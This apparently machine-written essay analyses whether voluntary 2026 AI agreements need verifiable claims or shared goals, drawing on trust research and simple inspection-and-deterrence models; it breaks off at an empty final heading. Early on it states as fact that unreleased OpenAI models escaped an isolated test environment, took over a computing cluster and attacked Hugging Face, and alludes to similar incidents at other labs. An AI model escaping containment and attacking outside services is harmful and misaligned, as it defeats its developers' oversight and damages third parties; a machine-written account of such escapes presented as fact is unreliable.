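# What Kind of Trust Agreements on AI Require: Verifiable Claims or Shared Goals

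## Current agreements on AI and the terms used to discuss them

An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments that companies or governments make to one another about how they will build, test or use AI systems. The main agreements of 2026 among leading developers, and between the United States and China, are voluntary. Keeping one can be expensive. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing loses sales, and it may also lose its place in the market if its rivals skip the testing. Each party therefore has to decide what to believe about the others. It can believe a specific statement that somebody has checked, such as "no training run exceeded this size", or it can believe that the others want the same outcome and will behave well where nobody checks.

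Many of the parties to agreements on AI are frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others are governments, especially those of the United States and China. The labs' work depends on compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model.

A series of accidents in 2026 gave companies and governments a reason to negotiate. In July, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

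### Companies and a government: the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is therefore not limited to hypothetical future systems.

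The text is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that a company training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into technical systems or enter them in unintended ways.
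2. An internal team that checks whether the controls and the monitoring work, and whether the company fixes the problems that come to light.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that the company acts on them.

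The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though its signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and treats the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Trump also doubted how much outsiders could inspect the models, which he told reporters are "very complex".

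The people involved disagree about how much the accord settles. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the document only "a start", as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei's description seems more accurate. Of the four layers, only the outside audit yields evidence from someone other than the company, and in Mascellino's description the auditor reports to the company's board. A rival that wants to know whether OpenAI has kept its word may have to rely on whatever OpenAI or its auditor publishes. Internal warnings alone are a weak safeguard. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026).

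### Two states: the United States and China

China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Afterward the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also reports the dialogue and the channel. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

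Some commentators have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone," though the likeness is loose so far because, as Berkowitz points out, nobody has made clear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who pushed for the channel, wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that as of November 17, before the talks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

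In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) declines to call the dialogue and the channel arms control because they have no verification or enforcement and do not restrain AI development in either country. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either may do. Such measures can be worth having between states that agree on little else, provided that both fear the same accident. Lonergan finds that both governments worry about what AI might do to decisions on nuclear weapons. In 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

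Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent said on American television that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows that he described the agreement in two ways during the interview. At one point he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another of a human taking part before either side launches a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the broader version but might well be consistent with the narrower one. Bessent described no way of verifying either.

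The Shenzhen statement does not rest on broader agreement about AI. In the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bessent told the interviewer that American labs must keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no contradiction, because in his view the rule about humans and military operations has nothing to do with competition. His view implies, whether or not he meant it to, that two rivals can keep a narrow promise while competing on nearly everything else.

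### Companies and states together: the Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had accepted outside audits in Washington six weeks earlier.

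The words "where appropriate" let each signatory decide when a test is required. A company that never commissioned one could still claim to have kept its promise, and no outsider could prove it wrong. Inspectors would not solve this problem, because the wording gives them no standard to check against.

### Proposals to slow down

None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs signed a letter about automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop new ones. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" this research. The letter does not bind their employers.

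IFP examined the three claims behind the letter. It found empirical support for the claim that the labs are approaching full automation of their research. The other two claims, that automation would bring serious risks and that an option to pace it is a good response, rest more on qualitative argument, but IFP thought them serious enough to justify preparation. It also objected that "pacing" could mean almost anything, so it offered a definition. Governments would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move staff and compute toward spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. This definition matters for trust as well as policy, because nobody can check a lab's claim to be pacing its research until a threshold is set.

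In September Amodei made a proposal of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of AI agents, misbehaving as OpenAI's had in July, could do catastrophic damage. By pacing he does not mean a halt to training. He means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

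- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and they report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Coordination among democracies. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
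- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that the evaluators had begun work, and outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. He also restated the plan's global step, in which the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls. Because the plan offers China an agreement while trying to keep China behind, it cannot depend on the two countries wanting the same future, which explains why it relies so heavily on verification.

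### The vocabulary of verification

Most of the terms used to discuss agreements on AI come from arms control. Suppose two states promise not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of compute. A state complies if it stays within the limit and cheats if it secretly exceeds the limit while claiming to comply.

Each state would probably start by submitting a declaration, which is its own account of its data centers, chips and large training runs. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitments. For example, inspectors might visit the declared data centers and compare the records there with the declaration. Even if everything in a declaration is accurate, it can mislead by leaving out a data center. Relevant activity that a party leaves out is called undeclared activity, and inspectors who visit only the declared sites may never find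 it.

Inspectors must also detect a violation early enough for the other parties to respond before it decides the outcome, which is called timely detection. How early that is depends on the speed of the response as much as on the skill of the inspectors. Suppose a forbidden training run takes ninety days and produces a model that gives its owner a decisive lead, and the other state needs thirty days to respond, perhaps by cutting off supplies of chips. The inspectors then have sixty days from the start of the run to find the evidence. If they find it on day seventy, they will be too late to protect anyone.

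A state may also openly attempt breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement quickly to gain an advantage before the others can respond. A state that already has the chips and trained staff could renounce the limit and start the forbidden training run the same day, even if all its earlier declarations had been true.

### What the parties have to believe

The agreements and proposals of 2026 differ in what a party must believe about the others before it can reasonably keep its own side.

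| Agreement or proposal | What a party must believe about the others |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | Rival companies really run the controls and audits they signed up to, even when skipping them would save time. |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The other government will send truthful warnings and will not exploit the ones it receives. |
| Shenzhen statement | The other side's forces will keep a human in the decision, even when a machine acting alone would be faster. |
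| Paris Call | The other signatories will report their own serious incidents and will not use "where appropriate" to escape testing. |
| July 2026 letter | Developers abroad would slow down too. |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | Nothing, for a company willing to go first, as Anthropic was. |
| Amodei: coordination among democracies | Every competing lab observes the same limit. |
| Amodei: global coordination | Authoritarian governments hold their own developers to the limit and run no undeclared projects. |

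Evidence could in principle settle several of these beliefs. An auditor can find out whether a company runs its controls, and an inspector can count chips. Other beliefs concern what someone will do in a future crisis. No inspection today can establish that Beijing or Washington would report an accident that humiliated it, or that a general losing a battle would wait for a human to approve each strike. This raises the question of whether the parties need only check one another's claims or must also share goals.

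## Trust in claims and trust in goals

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, agree to a fixed limit on the compute used to train any model, and A wants to know whether B has complied. A could have an auditor check B's records and conclude that the claim "no training run exceeded the limit" is true. Or A could conclude, from years of dealing with the people at B, that they fear oversized training runs as much as A does and would keep to the limit even if nobody checked.

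The auditor gives A trust in claims, the belief that a party's specific statements about conduct or equipment are true, based on evidence about those statements. The years of acquaintance give A trust in goals, the belief that a party wants the same outcomes and so will act well where nobody checks and no rule applies. A can trust B's claims one at a time, accepting its figures on training runs and rejecting those on security staff, but a belief about B's goals covers everything B does in the area.

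The two forms of trust support different predictions. Trust in claims lets A predict conduct that the terms cover, and only while the evidence keeps coming. A can't use an audit of this year's training runs to predict next year's unless the auditor returns or B has some continuing reason to comply. Trust in goals lets A predict conduct outside the terms, such as what B will do with a training method invented after the signing, or whether B will warn A of a danger that no clause requires it to report. However, A can trust B's goals and still know little about B's competence. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without the company wanting them to, which would have surprised even a partner that had judged OpenAI's intentions perfectly.

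### Reliance, confidence and assurance

People who say they trust an alarm clock merely rely on it, meaning that they act on the expectation that it will ring. Immanuel Kant's neighbors could rely on him in the same way because he took his walk at the same hour every day. He did not walk for their sake, and he would not have wronged anyone by skipping a day.

Many scholars want "trust" to mean more than this. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and Mayer et al. (1995), who define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Under the second definition especially, a state that keeps a treaty only because inspectors are watching the other side does not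 trust that side, and "trust in claims" is only well-informed reliance. This is a fair point about usage, but inspection is never complete, and a state that disarms because of an inspector's report still stands to lose if the inspector missed something.

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) distinguishes trust from confidence. He thought most expectations rest on confidence. People out for a Sunday walk expect that no car will leave the road and hit them. They hardly consider the possibility, partly because it is remote and partly because they would not know what else to do. Trust begins when someone chooses to take a risk they could have avoided. Parents who hire a babysitter could have stayed at home, and if the evening goes badly they will regret their own decision. Luhmann adds that the possible damage must be greater than the advantage sought,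 because otherwise the choice is an ordinary calculation and needs no trust.

By Luhmann's test, a company that signs a limit on training may well be trusting its rivals, whichever kind of evidence persuaded it. It could have refused to sign, and it might lose its whole market to a rival that cheats. A country with no frontier lab cannot avoid the risks of other countries' AI, so it can only have confidence or lack it. Luhmann expected people without confidence to feel alienated, and people without trust to stop doing the things that require it, such as investing. A government that lacked trust would presumably stay out of negotiations.

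*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) defines assurance as the perception that a partner's incentives will lead the partner to cooperate. It reserves the word "trust" for a bias toward judging a partner favorably when information about the partner is incomplete. Japanese business relations have a reputation for high trust, yet Yamagishi points out in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* that Alexis de Tocqueville and Francis Fukuyama attributed a high level of general trust to Americans. The distinction between assurance and trust may explain this disagreement, because firms that have dealt with each other for decades may cooperate because of their incentives, without their managers thinking especially well of strangers.

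Assurance is also limited to the relationship that supplies the incentives. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe's *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* reports two experiments in which uncertainty led people to commit themselves to particular partners, and people with high general trust did so less often. Commitment protects people from cheats, but it also means passing up better partners. Yamagishi and Yamagishi therefore regard it as a liability once outside opportunities become valuable enough.

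Assurance is close to interest in compliance, which is a party's own reason to keep an agreement. Interest in compliance is easily confused with trust in claims because inspectors often strengthen both. They find out what a party has done, and the party has a reason to comply because they might expose a violation. But either can exist without the other. Auditors might establish that a company has kept a limit for three years, even though the company would gain by breaking it tomorrow. Another company might have good reason to keep a limit that nobody has checked.

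This vocabulary is not settled. In an essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001), "confidence" means that people can predict one another, whether because of sanctions or a sense of sameness, and "trust" applies only to dealings with strangers where neither is available. By those definitions, trust in claims and trust in goals would both be kinds of confidence.

### How trust changes as parties get to know each other

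A party might start with one kind of trust and acquire another. Lewicki and Bunker, in *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships*, study how this happens between people who work together. Their model, as Lewicki and colleagues restate it, has three stages:

- Calculus-based trust. Each person compares the benefits of keeping up the relationship with the benefits of cheating on it or breaking it off. A reputation that cheating would ruin strengthens this kind of trust.
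- Knowledge-based trust. Each knows the other well enough to predict what he or she will do. The prediction need not be flattering. If a friend who promises to come at 7:00 always arrives at 7:30, the model counts the regularity toward trust.
- Identification-based trust. Each shares the other's desires and values to the point where one can act as the other's agent.

Few relationships reach identification, and many never leave the calculating stage, often because neither side needs more. A dry cleaner's customer wants clean clothes at a fair price, and the dry cleaner wants to be paid. A client can trust a stockbroker partly because securities law limits what the broker may do.

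Identification-based trust is trust in goals, and calculus-based trust is a judgment about whether the other party has an interest in complying. Trust in claims has no exact counterpart in the model. The closest is knowledge-based trust, but that comes from knowing a person, whereas an inspector can verify a stranger's statement.

The evidence for the stages is mixed. In 1998 Lewicki and a colleague asked people to rate different relationships on questions written for each kind of trust. The three kinds were distinct but correlated. Identification was highest for the person each respondent trusted most, and calculation was highest for professional contacts, but the results for knowledge-based trust were inconsistent. In later studies the questions did not measure calculus-based trust consistently across types of relationship, and the researchers dropped it. One of those studies followed relationships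 over time and found that trust develops within them. This gives some support to the hope that wary parties can come to trust each other more deeply. But the evidence comes from individuals, and a government or a company can change its leaders, and with them its aims, faster than a friend changes character. An agreement that requires identification on the day of signing would also demand a kind of trust that most working relationships never reach.

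### What formal rules can repair

When trust is missing, organizations often turn to contracts, written policies and procedures, but these often fail to restore it. To explain why, Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, distinguish task-specific reliability, which is whether somebody will do a particular job as expected, from value congruence, which is whether somebody holds the same values. They argue that formal rules address only doubts about reliability. The management scholar Joel Podolny goes further, concluding from their work that legal remedies make distrust over values worse because they are impersonal and binding.

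Sitkin and Roth support their theory with the case of how organizations responded to employees with HIV/AIDS when the disease was heavily stigmatized. Their theory would suggest that a sick leave policy can settle whether an ill colleague's work will get done, but is unlikely to change the mind of a coworker who takes the illness as a sign of bad morals. A companion article, *Legalistic organizational responses to catastrophic illness* (1993), concludes that legalistic responses protected organizations well against lawsuits and loss of legitimacy, but protected employees' rights only in part.

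This is thin support for a general law, because a single case can illustrate a theory without testing it against rivals, and a stigmatized disease is an especially hard case for written policy. Sitkin's own later research includes a case in which formal rules helped rebuild trust. *Why Institutional Trust Breaks Down and How to Rebuild It*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a textile factory in Jordan where the uprising of October 2000 strained relations between the Israeli owners and the local managers. The owners rebuilt trust by introducing policies of shared governance, and cooperation increased. Unlike an inspection regime, these policies gave the other side a share in decisions, which may be why they worked in a dispute about more than reliability. If so, the regular meetings to set standards that the White House Accord calls for might do more for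 trust in goals than its audits will.

Sitkin and Roth's two dimensions reappear in research on how the public judges risk. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a trust and confidence model in the applied context*, use "confidence", in a different sense from Luhmann's, for an expectation based on past performance, and "trust" for one based on similar values. In 2002 they surveyed 1,313 Swiss residents by telephone about the risks of electromagnetic fields, such as those around mobile phone masts. Both trust and confidence affected how willing people were to cooperate, meaning to accept such fields in their neighborhood.

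A single survey cannot establish whether trust in a mast's owner leads people to accept the mast, since people who have already accepted it may come to think better of its owner. Experiments are more helpful. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, found that the quality of an adviser's past advice and the similarity of the adviser's values worked as separate factors. However, according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 technical report, trust based on values influences confidence based on evidence in the fully developed model. Siegrist's note *Trust and Confidence* (2010) discusses the difficulty of distinguishing the two in research.

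That influence matters for agreements between rivals. If an inspector finds a two-week gap in a data center's logs, officials of a friendly government will probably blame a clerical error, while officials of a hostile one will suspect a secret training run. Trust in claims may rest on evidence, but a party that already thinks the worst of the other side will trust a claim less on the same evidence.

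### Encapsulated interest and the scale of goal overlap

Most real agreements involve neither complete evidence nor shared ends. A party often expects good conduct because it benefits the other party. The political theorist Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, based his account of trust on this case, which he called encapsulated interest. On his account, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to consider my interests; "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". A mechanic who hopes to service a customer's car for ten years has a reason to fix the brakes properly, even if he does not care about the customer. Luhmann traces the idea to early modern Europe, where writers began to describe society in terms of interests, which are reliable enough for other people to use.

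Some philosophers deny that encapsulated interest is trust. Lawrence Becker objected that it can't be distinguished from knowledge of other people and power over them. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks Becker oversimplifies. Two limits in Hardin's definition matter more to someone drafting an agreement than whether to call it trust. Encapsulated interest covers only "the relevant matter", and lasts only while the other party values the relationship. A company that expects to pull decisively ahead next year may stop needing its partners, and would then lose its reason to consider their interests.

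Encapsulated interest is the middle case between checking a party's claims and sharing its goals. It also suggests that shared goals are a matter of degree. The overlap can be almost complete or barely wide enough for one transaction, as on this scale:

| Goal overlap | What the parties have in common | What one party can predict about the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same ends | They want the same outcomes throughout the area that the agreement concerns. | Conduct outside the terms, including in situations that nobody foresaw |
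| A shared wish to avoid one disaster | They fear the same event, such as losing control of an AI system, and may disagree on everything else. | Conduct that plainly affects the danger, such as a warning of an imminent accident |
| An interest in keeping this deal only | Each gains more by carrying out the deal than by breaking it. | Conduct that the terms cover, for as long as the gain lasts |

Parties that want to avoid the same disaster may still break an agreement meant to prevent it. Two labs may both fear a catastrophe from rushed training, yet each may prefer that the other slow down. The shared fear gives them a reason to want an agreement, but each lab's reason to comply also depends on whether cheating would be detected and what would happen if it were.

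An experiment that Lewicki and colleagues describe suggests how much an agreement's terms matter when trust is lowest. In 1960 the psychologist Morton Deutsch led players in a game to believe that their counterparts were cooperative, competitive or individualistic (concerned only with their own results). Players cooperated significantly more when they thought their counterparts were cooperative than when they thought them competitive. When they thought them individualistic, the outcome depended heavily on the situation. Parties to an agreement can design part of their situation, for instance by exchanging things at the same moment so that neither has to go first. *When does competence matter* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports a related finding about individuals, which suggests that assurance from the situation may take the place of good character when people decide whether somebody's competence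 will be useful to them.

Good conduct is also weak evidence of where a party stands on the scale. A state will keep an agreement that benefits it, whether it shares its partner's goals or wants only the benefits. The difference shows when compliance becomes burdensome or when something happens that the agreement does not cover, and by then it may be too late to add inspectors.

### Three cases

In *Constructing International Politics*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (1995) remarked that the United States has less to fear from 500 British nuclear weapons than from five North Korean ones, because it counts Britain, but not North Korea, as a friend. He meant the example as an argument against neorealism, a theory of international relations in which the distribution of material power explains how states behave. Inspectors could settle a claim about numbers by proving that North Korea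 had exactly five weapons, but the United States would still fear what North Korea might do with them. The United States is calm about Britain's weapons because it trusts Britain not to use them against it, and a limit on numbers does not cover how weapons are used.

The example fits trust in goals well, but it does not prove that friendship alone explains the calm. Britain also has a large stake in its alliance with the United States, so Hardin could attribute the same calm to encapsulated interest. The neorealist John Mearsheimer, whom Wendt was answering, stressed that no state can be completely certain of another's intentions. Wendt accepts this but rejects the conclusions Mearsheimer draws from it. He writes that he cannot be certain of walking safely to class either, but that the possibility of an attack does not make one likely. This is a good reply for states with a long record of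 friendship, but it is less reassuring for states whose shared record consists mostly of suspicion.

A prisoner exchange is at the other end of the scale. Two enemies agree to swap twenty captives each at a bridge. Each wants its own people back but otherwise wants the other defeated. Officers first check faces and names against a list, which is trust in claims at its simplest. The prisoners then cross at the same time, so neither side has to release its captives first. If this design works, the exchange succeeds with almost no trust in goals. But its success predicts almost nothing else about how either side will behave. A side that released everyone on the list may still mistreat its other captives, or resume shelling an hour later, without breaking its word.

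If the enemies expect to exchange prisoners again, encapsulated interest also applies, because a side that substitutes a stranger for a captured pilot will get no pilots back next time. Each side can then predict how the other will behave over a series of exchanges instead of just one, but it still can't predict how the other will fight the war.

The third case is closer to the agreements of 2026. Two AI companies say they want AI to be safe, and each believes that its own lead would make the world safer. They agree that neither will start a training run above a certain size until an outside evaluator has tested its previous model. Both want to avoid a disaster, but they disagree about who should hold the power that comes with leading the field, so their goals differ more than their statements suggest.

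Companies with different goals can still keep an agreement on the matters its terms cover. An evaluator can report whether a required test took place before a training run began, and each company can act on the report without caring about the other's ambitions. The difference in goals matters much more outside the terms. Suppose one company finds a way to greatly improve its existing model without anything that counts as a training run. If the companies shared the same goals, it would tell the other and propose a new rule. But a company that sincerely believes its own leadership is the safest outcome has a safety reason to use the method quietly. Its sincerity makes the problem worse, because a merely greedy company might at least recognize that it was exploiting a loophole.

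## How much trust an agreement needs when cheating can be detected

Two companies with different goals can keep an agreement if each can find out whether the other is complying. But no evaluator catches every violation, so each company still has to judge how likely its rival is to cheat when it gets the chance. A simple model shows the extent to which better inspection can make up for doubts about the rival.

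### A model with two kinds of rival

A party to an agreement must decide whether to restrain itself or race. With probability t, its rival prefers mutual restraint and will restrain itself too. Otherwise the rival will cheat. Inspectors detect the cheating in time with probability q, and then both sides race. The party's payoff is:

- M if both sides restrain themselves
- E if the party races while the rival restrains itself
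- U if both race
- L if the rival cheats and nobody notices in time

The probability t measures a narrow kind of trust in the rival's goals, because the rival only has to prefer mutual restraint to winning by cheating. The probability q measures how far the party can rely on the rival's claim to be complying, because q is the chance that a false claim is detected in time.

A party that restrains itself can expect tM + (1 − t)[qU + (1 − q)L]. A party that races can expect tE + (1 − t)U. If M exceeds E, restraint pays when

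t/(1 − t) ≥ (1 − q)(U − L)/(M − E)

The left side is the odds that the rival prefers mutual restraint. On the right, U − L is how much worse it is to be cheated in secret than to have raced from the start, and M − E is how much better it is to join a willing rival in restraint than to exploit it. Better inspection shrinks the right side, so the party needs less trust.

Suppose M is 3, E is 2 and U is 1. The table shows the lowest t at which restraint is worthwhile, for a moderate loss and a very large one.

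| Chance of timely detection (q) | Trust needed if L = −6 | Trust needed if L = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.065 | 0.50 |

Enemies can sometimes keep agreements because inspection reduces how much trust they need. With the moderate loss and no inspection, the party has to be almost 90 percent sure that its rival will comply. If inspectors catch 99 violations in 100, the party is better off complying even when it thinks there is a 93 percent chance that the rival will cheat.

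### Losses that nobody can reverse

With the same inspectors, the required trust rises from 0.065 to 0.50 in the right-hand column. To bring it back down to 0.065, they could miss only about one violation in 1,400.

Inspection reduces the chance of a loss but not its size. A state that discovers its rival's secret missiles a year late can often still build its own. But if the rival has used that year to gain permanent control of a decisive technology, or to cause a catastrophe, it is too late for the state to respond. When inspectors miss such violations, the state's only protection is that the rival may not want to commit them, so the state again has to trust the rival's goals.

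An agreement's designers can also try to reduce the loss. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares types of AI agreement by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. It concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. In the model, a smaller lead moves L closer to U.

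If E exceeds M, trust cannot help, because the party would rather race even when it is certain that its rival will restrain itself (t = 1). Whether governments are in this position with advanced AI depends partly on how dangerous they think it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. It assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology, and it measures the harm from that disaster relative to the benefit of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

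For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about who would win, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for the harm a disaster would do. If the harm is below about 1.6, each state prefers to race even if the other pauses. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, which they call the world of "Trust", each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced, so trust no longer matters. The first threshold falls to about 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the benefit.

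A government's view of the technology therefore matters before its view of the rival. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising. These are good evidence of concern but don't show whether any government puts the cost above the threshold.

### What inspection does to a cheat

So far the rival's conduct has been fixed. But a rival that would cheat in secret might comply if it expected inspectors to catch it. Suppose that, compared with complying, cheating gains the rival G if nobody detects it and costs it P if somebody does. Inspection deters cheating when qP is at least (1 − q)G, or

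q ≥ G/(G + P)

If the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10 percent is enough.

Checking therefore catches some violations while the honest party can still respond, and it can also deter the rival from cheating. Above the deterrence threshold, even a rival that wants to win by cheating does better by complying. The honest party then needs to know that compliance is in the rival's interest, but it does not need to trust the rival's goals. Deterrence can also sustain some agreements in which E exceeds M, because a party gets E only while its rival keeps restraining itself, and a rival that notices the cheating will race too. Two parties that would each cheat if they could do so unnoticed can still keep an agreement if each expects to be caught.

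Insurance usually requires much better detection than deterrence does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a successful secret breakout and 1.0 from a race. This makes G 0.7 and P 1.5, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. With the moderate loss in the small model, a party that could not count on deterrence would need a t of 0.83 at that level of detection. A 32 percent chance of detection is therefore poor protection against a government that overestimates its ability to cheat in secret, or wants to win more than outsiders realize.

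The countries in Gan's example would not pay for a much higher chance of detection, because neither will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperation. At the start of the pause, spending up to that limit gives at most a 49 percent chance of detecting cheating in time. Gan chose the costs and payoffs for illustration, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between the chance of detection needed to deter cheating and the chance needed to protect the other country.

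The chance of timely detection can also fall even if inspectors remain just as effective. Compute keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader if it started when the pause began, but fewer than six if it started two years later. By about month 19, the burden of deterring a secret program exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating.

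Deterrence also works only if the honest party would carry out its threat to race. Gan finds that it may not when racing is extremely dangerous. In a version of the model where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race against it. No amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A shared fear of disaster can therefore make the countries' threats less believable.

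### Reassurance between states

Inspectors raise q, and states can raise t by reassuring each other. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that trustworthy states can do this with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's model and tests it. A benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner, while a hostile player prefers exploitation. Trust is the probability that a player assigns to its partner being benign, which is the same quantity as t. However, both players in the model are uncertain about each other. A benign rival may still race because it doubts the party, so a high t is not enough unless the rival also has some reason to trust it.

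The players meet twice, usually for smaller stakes the first time. If the first stakes are tiny, a hostile player may cooperate to lure its partner into a bigger risk later. If they are very large, a benign player may not dare to cooperate. Within a range between these extremes, benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not, so each player can infer the other's goals from whether it cooperates. Kydd concludes that such a range exists no matter how little the players trust each other at first.

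Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play the game for money. In the second round, two benign players earned $1 each if both cooperated and 33 cents each if both defected. A benign player who defected against a cooperating partner earned 67 cents, and one who cooperated with a defecting partner earned nothing. Under the small model's formula, cooperating at these payoffs without inspection requires a t of 0.5. The experimenters told players that the chance of a benign partner was one third, one half or two thirds.

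As Kydd predicted, cooperating at higher first-round stakes was a stronger signal that a player was benign. Benign players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But initial distrust continued to hinder cooperation, contrary to the theory. When the initial chance of a benign partner was one third, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, not governments, but they knew the exact payoffs and odds, which governments never do.

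Kydd's argument also suggests that good inspection makes a rival's goals harder to learn, because hostile and benign rivals behave alike if inspection deters both. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Powers, 2025) models trust as monitoring a partner less once it has cooperated enough. This saves effort, but a patient cheat could cooperate until the monitoring drops. A party that wants to learn its rival's goals has to give the rival a real chance to cheat, one tempting enough that a hostile rival would take it but small enough that the party would survive the cheating.

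### Enmity and information in a race

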